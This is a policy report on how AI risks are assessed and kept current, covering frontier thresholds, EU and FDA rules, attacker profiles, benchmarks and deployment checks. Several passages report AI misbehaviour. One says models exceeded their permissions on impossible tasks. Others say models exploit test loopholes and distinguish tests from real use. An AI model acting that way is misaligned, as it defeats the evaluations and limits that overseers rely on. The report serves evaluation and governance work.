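A risk assessment of a tool that ranks job applicants starts from how the tool will be used. The developer of a general-purpose model often can't start there, because one customer may build the model into hospital software, another into a homework helper and another into a tool that looks for flaws in computer code. If risk depends on context, the developer has to assess the model before release without knowing its uses, the most important input.

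Developers can't always wait to see what people do with a model. Some publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. As Zhang points out, the developer of an open-weight model can't take it back, monitor its use or stop people from removing its safeguards.

Safety standards normally deal with uncertainty about use by requiring a description of the intended use and any foreseeable misuse. Ziosi and colleagues found that such descriptions are hard to write for the most advanced models. Such a model's capabilities depend on its prompts, the tools connected to it and the software around it, and most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically. Existing AI risk management standards mostly address narrow-task systems because standards bodies largely developed them before general-purpose models arrived.

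### Can a model be safe on its own?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without naming a context. The essay, published in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, mainly concerns misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias.

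Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email might tell someone to open an attachment before a deadline, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model doesn't have access to when it writes the email. A developer could therefore stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Similarly, most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to avoid ever helping one. Even a model that never wrote anything false could help with disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

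They conclude that most defences belong outside the model, such as in email scanners. They also want assessors to measure marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to what people can do with existing tools. Their exceptions include sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket rules don't help anyone choose between them. One reason to test the model itself is that many uses share its capabilities. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, it may be able to do so through a coding assistant or a general chatbot, so one test can inform thousands of assessments. A test can also set an upper limit on what users are likely to achieve with the model. If experts give it all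 the help they can and it still can't complete a harmful task, an ordinary user is unlikely to do better with it, so a developer can largely rule out that harm without knowing who the users will be.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They would keep red teaming, in which people deliberately try to misuse a model or make it fail, but as an early warning so that others can prepare defences. They would also prefer outsiders to do it, because developers have a reason not to look very hard. A developer that finds its model useful for hacking, and can't prevent that, has to admit that it is knowingly releasing such a model.

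The two sides therefore disagree less about testing capabilities than about how much a developer can achieve by changing or withholding a model. Events have since strengthened the case for withholding. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor cited an analysis that rated the marginal risk of open models for automatically detecting software flaws as low. Zhang reports that by April 2026 Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from general release because of cybersecurity concerns. This decision is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety depends on context, because restricting access is a way of controlling context. But Anthropic based the decision on what the model could do, before the public had used it.

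### From a scenario to a threshold

Developers of the most advanced models have adopted a common outline for assessing risk. They choose a few severe harms, such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, and write scenarios of how each could happen. They then test models for the capabilities each scenario requires and compare the results with thresholds. The companies promise to add safeguards, limit access to verified users or withhold the model if it crosses a threshold. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

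This approach reverses the usual order of an assessment. The developer doesn't know what people will do with the model, but it can work out what someone would need to cause a particular disaster and whether the model supplies it. However, this leaves out ordinary failures. A model that sometimes misreports a patient's test results could do serious harm in a hospital without coming near any of these thresholds.

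The scenario matters because the same capability can be trivial or decisive, depending on what else an attacker needs. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends identifying the bottleneck that a model removes and what the attacker could already do. In an imaginary attack with five steps, all of which must succeed, an amateur with a 50% chance at each of four steps and a 2% chance at the fifth would succeed about once in 800 attempts (0.5⁴ × 0.02 = 0.125%). A model that made one of the easier steps certain would double the chance to 0.25%, while a model that made the hard step certain would raise it to 6.25%, fifty times the original. Both models would get the same score on a test that recorded only whether a model could complete a step.

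Zhang describes three main kinds of test. Automated tests, such as a set of 322 questions written by virologists about laboratory problems, are easy to repeat. In expert red teaming, specialists act as attackers. Uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who don't. In one trial, published in March 2026 by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, novices with access to several language models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only an internet search. Such a trial measures risk more directly than a set of questions given to a model, because it includes human users and a baseline. But the tasks tested knowledge, and growing a virus is harder than answering questions about how to do it.

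Test results are only one input to a risk estimate, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that published estimates mostly cover only capabilities. A threshold such as "gives a novice meaningful help with a known weapon" does not specify how many novices would try, how many would succeed or how many people would die. Two companies could therefore agree on the threshold but disagree widely about the danger.

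The upper-limit argument has also become harder to use, because models fail fewer of the tests. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, and expected that ruling out its next capability threshold might soon be difficult or impossible. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies had already released models with extra safeguards in 2025, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices who wanted biological weapons. They add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. A failed test is therefore reassuring only if the model would also fail in real use.

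### What the EU's code settles

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those with what the law calls systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way to meet these duties, and its rules on risk assessment are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules.

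| Part of the assessment | What the chapter fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four that everyone must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Which others its model poses |
| Scenarios | Every risk needs them | How many, and in how much detail |
| Tests | State-of-the-art methods, some open-ended testing and usually outside evaluators | Which tests to run |
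| Estimate | It must cover both probability and severity | Whether to use a word such as "moderate", a grid or numbers |
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, at least one of which the model has not reached | Where each tier begins |
| Safety margin | It must allow for weak tests, later improvements and safeguards that fail | How large it is |
| Decision | No release unless the risks are acceptable | What counts as acceptable |

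The chapter is specific about testing. For example, it suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and indicates what qualifications the testers should have. Testing still depends partly on how the model might be used, because evaluators have to give it the kind of tools it will probably have in real products and be as skilled at getting the most out of it as the attackers in the scenario.

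Companies have more freedom towards the bottom of the table, where the judgements are hardest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own acceptable level of risk but must define it in advance, which prevents them from adjusting it just before a release. This protection is limited because a company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, but may update it later if it logs what changed and why. The European AI Office can see from the log that a limit has changed, but the log does not prevent the change.

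A company can skip the outside evaluation if its new model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on relevant benchmarks and the company foresees no materially different scenario or other reason for concern. This is practical because showing that a model is no worse than the reference is much easier than showing that it is safe enough. But a model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the reference without having gone through the new process, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model is then compared with a baseline that includes any risks nobody noticed in the old one.

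### Twelve companies and their attackers

Companies that follow the same outline can still test for different things. Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the frameworks that twelve developers had published by 21 April 2026. These are some of them:

| Developer | Attacker in weapons scenarios | Attacker in cyber scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | A moderately skilled person, for example with undergraduate-level knowledge |
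| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds; for novel threats, teams with experts and moderate resources | No description |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced states |
| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Microsoft | From people with a general scientific education to those with doctorates | From low-skilled people to well-resourced experts |
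| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia | No description | No description |

Some variety is reasonable, since a company may set one threshold for amateurs and another for experts. But evaluators have to guess what terms such as "well-resourced" and "moderately skilled" mean. Zhang asks whether a test should count a success in five attempts or in a hundred. If a model completes a task in 2% of attempts, an attacker who makes five attempts has about a 10% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵), and an attacker who makes a hundred has about an 87% chance. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker can tell which one worked. A company that set its limit at 50% would therefore clear the model if it assumed five attempts but fail it if it assumed a hundred.

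Much of this would be easy to standardise. For the theft of a model's weights, the European Commission's chapter already describes one attacker as the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. It gives no such figures for people who misuse a model, and lets companies decide which attackers are relevant. A committee could write two or three standard profiles and require every company to report results for them, alongside any attackers the company considers more realistic. The results would at least cover the same attackers, although companies might prepare their models for those attackers and neglect the rest.

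Zhang also found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not published descriptions of this kind. Open-weight developers have the most reason to think about attackers before release, because they can do little afterwards.

### Three hacking tests and their costs

Even if a company knows its attacker, it still has to choose a test. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the European AI Office, examined how much testing the EU can fairly demand. EU law requires any mandatory evaluation to be suitable, necessary and balanced, and they turned each requirement into something an evaluator could check.

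A suitable evaluation provides a minimum amount of information about the risk. They give four criteria for this:

- It should be realistic. A hacking test might include the incomplete information and noisy inputs that real attackers face.
- It should be sensitive enough to detect a meaningful change in performance, so it can't be so easy that every model passes or so hard that every model fails.
- It should be specific to the risk, measuring abilities that play a part in the scenario.
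- It should be rigorous, which means that it measures what it is supposed to and does so reliably.

An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation gives at least as much information with less burden. It is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit.

Mougan and colleagues draw this as a graph with burden on one axis and effectiveness on the other. Each testing method is a curve, because an evaluator can get more information from it by accepting the greater burden of more tasks or better tools. The outer edge of all the curves is the Pareto frontier, where an evaluator can learn more only by accepting a greater burden. Every evaluation on the frontier is "necessary" in the legal sense, so the regulator still has to choose one.

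Their case study compares HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym, the three hacking tests used earlier to illustrate screening. The table shows what each test reveals and what it costs.

| | HonestCyberEval | BountyBench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model has to do | Exploit planted flaws after receiving the code that contains them | Complete various tasks from across an attack, in conditions like those of professionals | Find and exploit flaws from start to finish, in a large and varied collection |
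| What the evaluator learns | A failure suggests that a real attack is unlikely, but a success reveals little | Where the model fails, and whether it is gradually improving | How often it succeeds, with more statistical confidence |
| What it costs | Little to set up or run | Several systems to set up and connect, and more computing | Apparently the most, largely because of the number of tasks |

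The comparison ranks the costs but gives no figures, so nobody could use it to calculate whether the extra information is worth the money. Precision can quickly become expensive. If a hypothetical model fails all 30 tasks in a test, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as about 10%, because a model with that rate would fail 30 in a row about 4% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 tasks, with the model failing every one, and the result still would not show whether the tasks resemble a real attack.

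All three tests in the case study concern the same harm and the same kind of software, which removes most of the differences that make AI risks hard to compare. Even so, the information they provide can differ in several ways, since one test can be more realistic and another more precise. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which matters more requires a value judgement. Choosing weights is therefore a problem even within a single risk, as it is when combining fairness and privacy into one score.

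Under one proposal, regulators judging the burden of testing would consider the provider's size, its release strategy and how far it created its own constraints. A company that leaves itself a week for testing presumably can't plead lack of time. Taking the provider's situation into account means that two companies with equally dangerous models could face different tests.

No one has yet established how much information is enough for an evaluation to count as suitable. Ziosi and colleagues divide the open problems in managing the risks of advanced AI into those where scientists don't agree, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but don't do it. A standard can help a lot when people aren't doing what they agree on, but much less when the science is missing. A committee that set a minimum amount of information today would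 mostly be recording its members' guesses.

### Completing the assessment where the model is used

Unlike the developer, deployers know what they want the model for, but they need a method for turning that knowledge into an assessment. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a procedure for working out what to measure before anyone chooses a test.

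One example is an imaginary public rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants to hire controllers in 20 regions. It plans to buy a tool that ranks applicants and includes a chatbot that recruiters can question about them. The assessors first collect company policies, the supplier's documents and a map of the existing hiring process, then interview recruiters, managers and senior leaders. They turn worries about the tool into defined things to measure. Productivity covers whether the tool saves staff time or creates extra work, and over-reliance covers the worry that staff will lose skills by depending on it.

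For each of these, the assessors describe how the harm could come about. Recruiters have many applications and little time, so they may accept the top-ranked candidates by default. The chatbot's summary may also shape their opinion of a candidate before they read the application. The assessors then produce a short document called a Context Brief, which lists the people involved, the decisions, the pressures on staff, the possible routes to harm and the evidence still missing. For example, the rail operator would need to know how often recruiters overrule the ranking and whether anyone records it.

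The brief also separates questions that a computer test can answer from those that require observing people at work. An evaluator could use a computer test to check whether the ranking changes when an applicant rewords a sentence. To find out whether tired recruiters read past the fifth name, the evaluator would have to watch them, or at least examine records of what they opened.

Holmes and colleagues intend the procedure to work in many settings, and it probably could, because it leaves the metrics and limits to be set later. Its results depend on the skill of whoever runs it and on documents that are often incomplete or out of date. They have not tried it in a real deployment, so it is not yet known how long it takes or whether two teams would write similar briefs.

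### Seventeen applications in Singapore

Singapore has tried something similar with working products. In February 2025, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They came from Singapore and eight other places and represented ten industries. Twelve of the 17 applications were for internal users and five were for external users. A person remained involved in the process in twelve of the 17.

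The rules excluded much of what is usually called assessment. Each application had to be live or in preparation for launch. The testers had to come from another organisation, examine the whole application as well as the underlying model, and run technical tests rather than check compliance with procedures.

Most participants cared about accuracy and robustness, rules specific to their use, and harmful content. They rarely used standard benchmarks except to check for harmful content in applications open to outsiders. Most wrote test questions for the particular application, but few had enough historical data, so people and AI models had to produce more. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes a tool at Changi General Hospital that summarises colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommends what to do next. SoftServe, a consulting company, tested whether the tool's summaries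 were accurate and whether its recommendations followed an American clinical guideline, neither of which a general benchmark would have measured.

The main advice from the pilot was to spend time at the start deciding what to test. Participants also found it useful to check intermediate steps, since the final output may not show where an error began. They mostly relied on people or other language models to mark the answers. People could not mark everything at scale, but a model needed careful design and comparison with human judgement before anyone could trust its marks. The pilot found that human experts were critical at every stage.

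The exercise is good evidence that outsiders can test real applications in a few months, since the foundation published its findings in May 2025. It is weaker evidence about risk because it dealt with technical performance, which is only one part of a risk assessment. Organisations willing to open their products to outside testers may also be more careful than average.

Participants asked for industry standards on what to test and how. The Singaporean agency responded with voluntary guidelines. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks they covered at that stage: invented answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack. These are sensible choices because many applications share these risks. The hospital would still have to write its own test of whether the advice followed the guideline.

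### What deployers can't see

A deployer can study its own staff and customers, but it depends on the supplier for much of what it knows about the model. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* covers a 2026 report that found that deployers often rely on suppliers' benchmark scores and demonstrations, and that neither reliably predicts performance in real conditions. For example, a hospital that wanted to know whether its test cases were in the model's training data would have to ask the developer and trust the answer.

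The EU's code does little to fill this gap. Under its safety chapter, companies send the AI Office a detailed report on each model but publish only a summary, with sensitive material removed, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The report covers dangers such as nuclear weapons and loss of control, which are not the risks a hospital or rail operator most needs to know about. Developers also have incomplete information about how their models are used, because they have to document how others build the models into products only as far as they are aware of it.

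Even a deployer with complete information about its own use would miss the risk of many deployments failing at once. Suppose 1,000 organisations build on the same model, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten organisations have one in a typical year. If they all come from a single flaw in the model, most years have no failures, but about once a century all 1,000 organisations have one together. Each organisation would correctly put its own risk at 1% in both cases, so only someone who could see all the deployments could tell the two cases apart.

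## Risks that change after the assessment

An assessment covers a model's deployments only as they are at the time, even if a regulator could see all of them. A week later, the supplier may change the model, or a hospital using it may give it to different staff. The guidance to the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* warns that there is no "final version" of an AI system to validate against. Many organisations still assess a system only once, which *RAI Risk Assessment*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists among the drawbacks of current practice.

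### Four kinds of change

Different changes put different parts of an assessment out of date.

| What changes | Example | What goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The supplier retrains the model or connects it to email | The test results, and the hazard list if the system can do something new |
| Its surroundings | Emergency doctors start using software that only specialists used before | The estimate |
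| What attackers and other AI systems can do | Criminals get a model that is better at finding software flaws | The estimate, and any test that assumed weaker attackers |
| What people know about harm | Researchers discover a new way for the system to fail, or find that a known harm is worse than they thought | The hazard list or the threshold |

When a supplier retrains a model, the old test results no longer describe the current version. Even if the new version scores higher, it can make errors that the old one didn't. If errors on 1,000 scans fall from 50 to 40, the model may have stopped making 40 of the old errors and started making 30 new ones, which doctors used to the old version won't expect. Giving a model new tools can also add hazards. A chatbot that drafts letters can mislead whoever reads the draft, but once it can send them, it can also disclose a patient's records to a stranger.

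The risk from software can rise when conditions change where it is used, even if the software stays the same. Suppose stroke software misses 5% of bleeds, and one scan in ten shows a bleed. It then misses five bleeds per thousand scans. If the hospital becomes a regional centre and one scan in five shows a bleed, it misses ten per thousand. The 5% figure is still correct, but the original estimate of missed bleeds is now half the true number. If the hospital also replaces its scanner, the 5% figure may also be wrong, because the new images no longer resemble those in the test.

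Attackers can make an assessment obsolete even if the provider and deployer change nothing. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. A security test from last year shows only how the system held up against the attack tools available then. Other AI systems can also make an assessment obsolete, even when nobody intends harm. For instance, a tool that ranks job applicants by their cover letters becomes less useful when most applicants have a chatbot write theirs.

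New knowledge about risks often comes from accidents. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none of the cases. An assessor working before the incident might not have listed this hazard. New knowledge can also change the level at which a known hazard is considered a concern. US health officials lowered that level for lead in children's blood from 60 micrograms per decilitre in the 1960s to 10 in 1991, as evidence of harm at low doses built up.

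Nobody is well placed to notice all of these changes. The supplier knows when it updates the model, and these updates are the only changes that reliably have a date. The hospital knows who uses the model, and security agencies and researchers may learn about new attacks and harms before the supplier or the hospital does.

### Ten times in a year

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the best-known measures of how fast models are improving. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. A two-hour horizon refers to the person's time,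 and the model itself usually takes much less.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). An organisation that reviews its assessments once a year would then face attackers whose tools could handle software tasks about ten times as long as at the last review.

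The trend in time horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If a regulator set a limit of 24 hours, an error of that size would move the date at which models crossed it by about four months.

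Some tenfold increases in time horizon are also easier to achieve than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours.

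The horizon measures capability, which is only one input to a risk estimate, so no multiplier converts growth in the horizon into growth in risk. A year ago, models could already carry out a scam that takes a skilled person ten minutes, so a tenfold longer horizon adds little to the likelihood of such a scam. A break-in that takes a skilled person 20 hours may go from unlikely to an even chance. The same improvement can reduce risk if software companies use the model to find and fix flaws in their software before criminals find them.

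METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and METR found that models did worse on messier ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on the benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a reason to doubt forecasts about office work, but it is less reassuring about hacking, where an attacker can often choose the target and try again after failing.

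### A test that lasted fourteen months

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems in its top level, Tier 4, and Epoch once said on its website that some of them might resist AI for decades. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese technology report, gives the best score at the launch in July 2025 as about 5%. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3%, which would be three of the 48 problems that Epoch kept private. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

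The current version has 43 problems, two of them public. A model that answered 40 of the other 41 correctly would score 97.6%, and a later model could beat that by one problem at most, however much better it was.

Tests of hacking or biology, which are used to measure danger, can stop being informative in the same way as mathematics problems. Once every new model passes, a pass no longer helps an assessor tell a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one. OpenAI's test of overstepping is limited at the other end of the scale, because GPT-6 Astra has already scored zero. The test can show that a later model is worse, but not that it is better.

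The test had also changed. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch gave models ten times as much text to work with in November 2025, because they kept running out, and corrected two problems the following January. A larger revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected twelve problems and removed seven. These changes can't explain a rise from about 5% to 97.6%, but they could easily matter to a company whose model was a few points from a legal limit.

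Epoch's next test is much harder. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom asked five models to prove or disprove 68 problems that were unsolved as of August 2026, in a form that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero, so the new test could not separate those four either. At up to $300 per problem for each model, the test could have cost $102,000.

El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, observe that benchmarks used to last years but now last months. They recommend designing new ones so that the best models initially score between 0.1% and 10%. Tier 4 met that recommendation but lasted only fourteen months. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* was more optimistic, saying that people can still devise unsaturated tests, though it takes more ingenuity than before. Both views can be right. A standard that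 names one test will probably outlast it, and whoever maintains the standard will have to pay skilled people to design replacements.

### What change does to a standard

El Filali and Bedar think regulators avoid prescribing particular tests partly because AI changes so quickly. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but does not name any.

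The argument is good against fixed lists of tests but much weaker against the rest of a method. Setting the criteria before looking at the results makes as much sense for this year's models as it did for the last generation's. So does keeping a register that records each hazard, its estimate and the person responsible. METR has kept the same definition of a time horizon since March 2025 while changing the tasks used to measure it. Records do need some revision, because a form with one box for accuracy has no obvious place to note that one of an AI agent's fifty actions was harmful.

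Some risk thresholds remain usable for longer than others as technology changes. The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours isn't tied to any technology, so it can apply to aircraft that nobody has designed yet. A limit defined as a test score is usable only as long as the test is. Limits based on other technical quantities fall in between. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can amend that figure. Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly improve models by letting them use more computing power when they answer, which could make a model more dangerous without bringing it any closer to the training threshold.

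A threshold defined by harm lasts longer than a fixed test score, but it is harder to apply because experts have to work out from the latest tests whether a system meets it. They have to repeat this work every time the tests change, which a fixed score was supposed to avoid.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench useless measures if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait. A standards body can partly avoid this by standardising the assessment steps and records now and putting the tests in a separate document that is easier to change.

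### Keeping an assessment current

A reassessment trigger is an event or measurement that requires someone to repeat part of an assessment. The UK toolkit tells teams to reassess "as required" and suggests some occasions, such as an update to the underlying model. This flexibility helps conscientious teams, but it also lets a team with a deadline decide that no reassessment is required. Agreeing the triggers in advance removes that choice. Somebody then has to watch for them, though, and a supplier can avoid a trigger by splitting one large update into several small ones. A list of triggers will also miss changes that nobody thought of.

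Continuous monitoring can catch some risks that change after the assessment. The deployer tracks how the system behaves in use, for example how often staff correct it or what kinds of cases it receives. This works well for frequent errors that someone notices soon afterwards, but badly for errors that are discovered late or never, such as rejecting a job applicant who would have been excellent. Monitoring also means storing more data about patients or customers, which is itself a risk, and it detects a harm only after somebody has suffered it. Many monitoring systems fail because nobody has time to read the alerts.

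Standards bodies can also keep the tests in a separate library that specialists revise without reopening the standard. This matters especially in Europe, where a standard can take years to write. METR's tasks show how such a library works. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and changed or removed others that had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. When it then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, the results changed somewhat.

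When tests are revised, a regulator who wants to compare a new model with one it approved two years ago has to run the old model on the new tests, if the old model still exists. METR says that evaluating one model typically takes at least one to two weeks, including about a thousand runs and a human check of those in which the model may have cheated. Keeping some old tasks in every revision would help link the two sets of scores, but developers have had the longest to prepare for those tasks.

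### Approving changes before they happen

A fourth remedy, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for medical devices that contain AI, is to approve changes in advance. A company normally needs a new review before it can sell a device with a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That rule suits a hip implant better than a model its maker wants to retrain every few months, so in December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve planned changes along with the device. Once the FDA has approved a company's "predetermined change control plan", the company can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

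The FDA's guidance, which it finalised for AI devices in December 2024, asks for a plan with these parts:

- a description of each planned change, specific enough for someone to verify
- a protocol for making it, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests, the results the new version must achieve and the way the company will release it
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together

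A plan for stroke software might let the company release a version retrained on images from new brands of scanner, as long as it misses no more bleeds than the old version on scans kept out of training. The company can't use the plan to make the software recommend drugs, because changes have to stay within the device's intended use.

The scheme standardises how a company and a regulator agree on tests and limits, but they set the tests and limits separately for each device. The EU's AI Act has a related rule for high-risk systems that keep learning in use. Changes that the provider specified at the original assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment.

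Assessing changes in advance is harder because the company has to predict what it will want to change, and the FDA's reviewers have to judge a version that doesn't exist yet. A company that builds its product on another firm's general-purpose model may be unable to write a credible plan unless it can keep the current version until it has tested the next. A plan for retraining also doesn't help when the conditions of use change, such as when a hospital starts using software meant for adults on children. Ordinary risk management standards require makers of medical devices to keep watching for such problems after sale.

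### A hospital tool with a new model every month

A hypothetical hospital uses an AI tool to draft discharge letters, including the list of medicines each patient should take at home. A doctor checks and signs every letter. The hospital sends 20,000 letters a year and the tool saves five minutes on each, or about 1,670 hours a year. The supplier updates the model every month. For a full assessment, pharmacists, doctors and IT staff spend a total of 300 hours over six weeks reviewing the hazards, testing the tool and watching colleagues use it.

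Repeating the full assessment after every update would take 3,600 hours a year, more than twice what the tool saves. Even six full assessments a year would take more time than the tool saves. Hiring more assessors wouldn't be enough, because each assessment would finish about two weeks after the supplier had replaced the version it covered.

The hospital can instead do a short check every month and save the full assessment for when it needs one. Say that the original assessment found a serious medicine error in 2% of drafts, before the doctor's check. Before switching to a new version, pharmacists run it on 500 records picked at random from the previous month and count the serious errors. They should find about ten. The trigger rule could then look like this:

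| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| The check finds 16 or more serious errors | Keeps the old version and fully assesses the new one |
| The supplier switches to a different base model or adds a function, such as sending the letters | Does a full assessment before using it |
| A new ward or group of patients starts using the tool | Tests it on their records and estimates their risk separately |
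| Doctors correct half as many drafts as they used to | Watches doctors at work, in case they have stopped reading the drafts |
| A security agency warns of a new kind of attack on such tools | Repeats the security test and updates the estimate |
| Any hospital reports serious harm from a similar tool | Reviews the hazard list and the limit within two weeks |
| A year passes without a full assessment | Does one |

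If the new version is no worse than the original, chance alone will produce 16 or more errors about one month in twenty. If the error rate has doubled to 4%, the check will catch it about 85% of the time. Lowering the trigger to 13 errors would catch about 96% of such cases, but would raise a false alarm about one month in five. Needless assessments would then take roughly 740 hours a year, compared with about 170 at a trigger of 16. Statistics alone can't settle how much staff time a better chance of catching a bad update is worth, so the hospital has to decide.

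The trigger of 16 stays tied to the original assessment. If the hospital compared each version only with the previous one, errors could grow by 10% a month, tripling within a year, without any single update looking alarming.

If a monthly check takes 20 hours and the hospital does two full assessments a year, one scheduled and one triggered, the total is 840 hours a year, about half of what the tool saves. This works only if the supplier announces each update and keeps the old version running while the pharmacists check the new one. The hospital should get both promises into the contract, since it will have little bargaining power after signing.

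A monthly check of 500 drafts at one hospital will usually miss rare errors. A mistake that occurs in one draft in 10,000, such as a fatal combination of drugs, would appear in only about one monthly sample in twenty. But if 40 hospitals used the same tool, ran the same check and defined "serious error" the same way, together they would examine 20,000 drafts a month and could expect to find about two such mistakes.

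## General standards that prescribe steps and leave the limits open

Most general standards for AI risk prescribe steps and records, because these go out of date slowly and suit very different industries. They let the organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. This keeps their scope wide, but a company can follow one faithfully and still not know whether its product is safe enough to sell.

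### What four general frameworks fix

| Framework | What it fixes | What the organisation decides |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 (2018) | Vocabulary and the order of the steps, for any kind of risk | Methods, criteria and limits |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | The same steps, with examples of risk sources specific to AI | Which sources matter, how to estimate the risks, and the limits |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | A management system for AI, with policies, responsibilities, repeated assessments and records | Its risk criteria, and which of the listed controls it needs |
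| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and the outcomes to aim for under each | Metrics, priorities and risk tolerance |

ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 offer guidance, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, so an outside auditor can certify that a company meets them. The certificate shows that the company has a working system for managing AI, but not that it chose sensible limits. NIST declined to prescribe a risk tolerance in its voluntary framework because it considers the acceptable level of risk specific to each use. It leaves such details to profiles.

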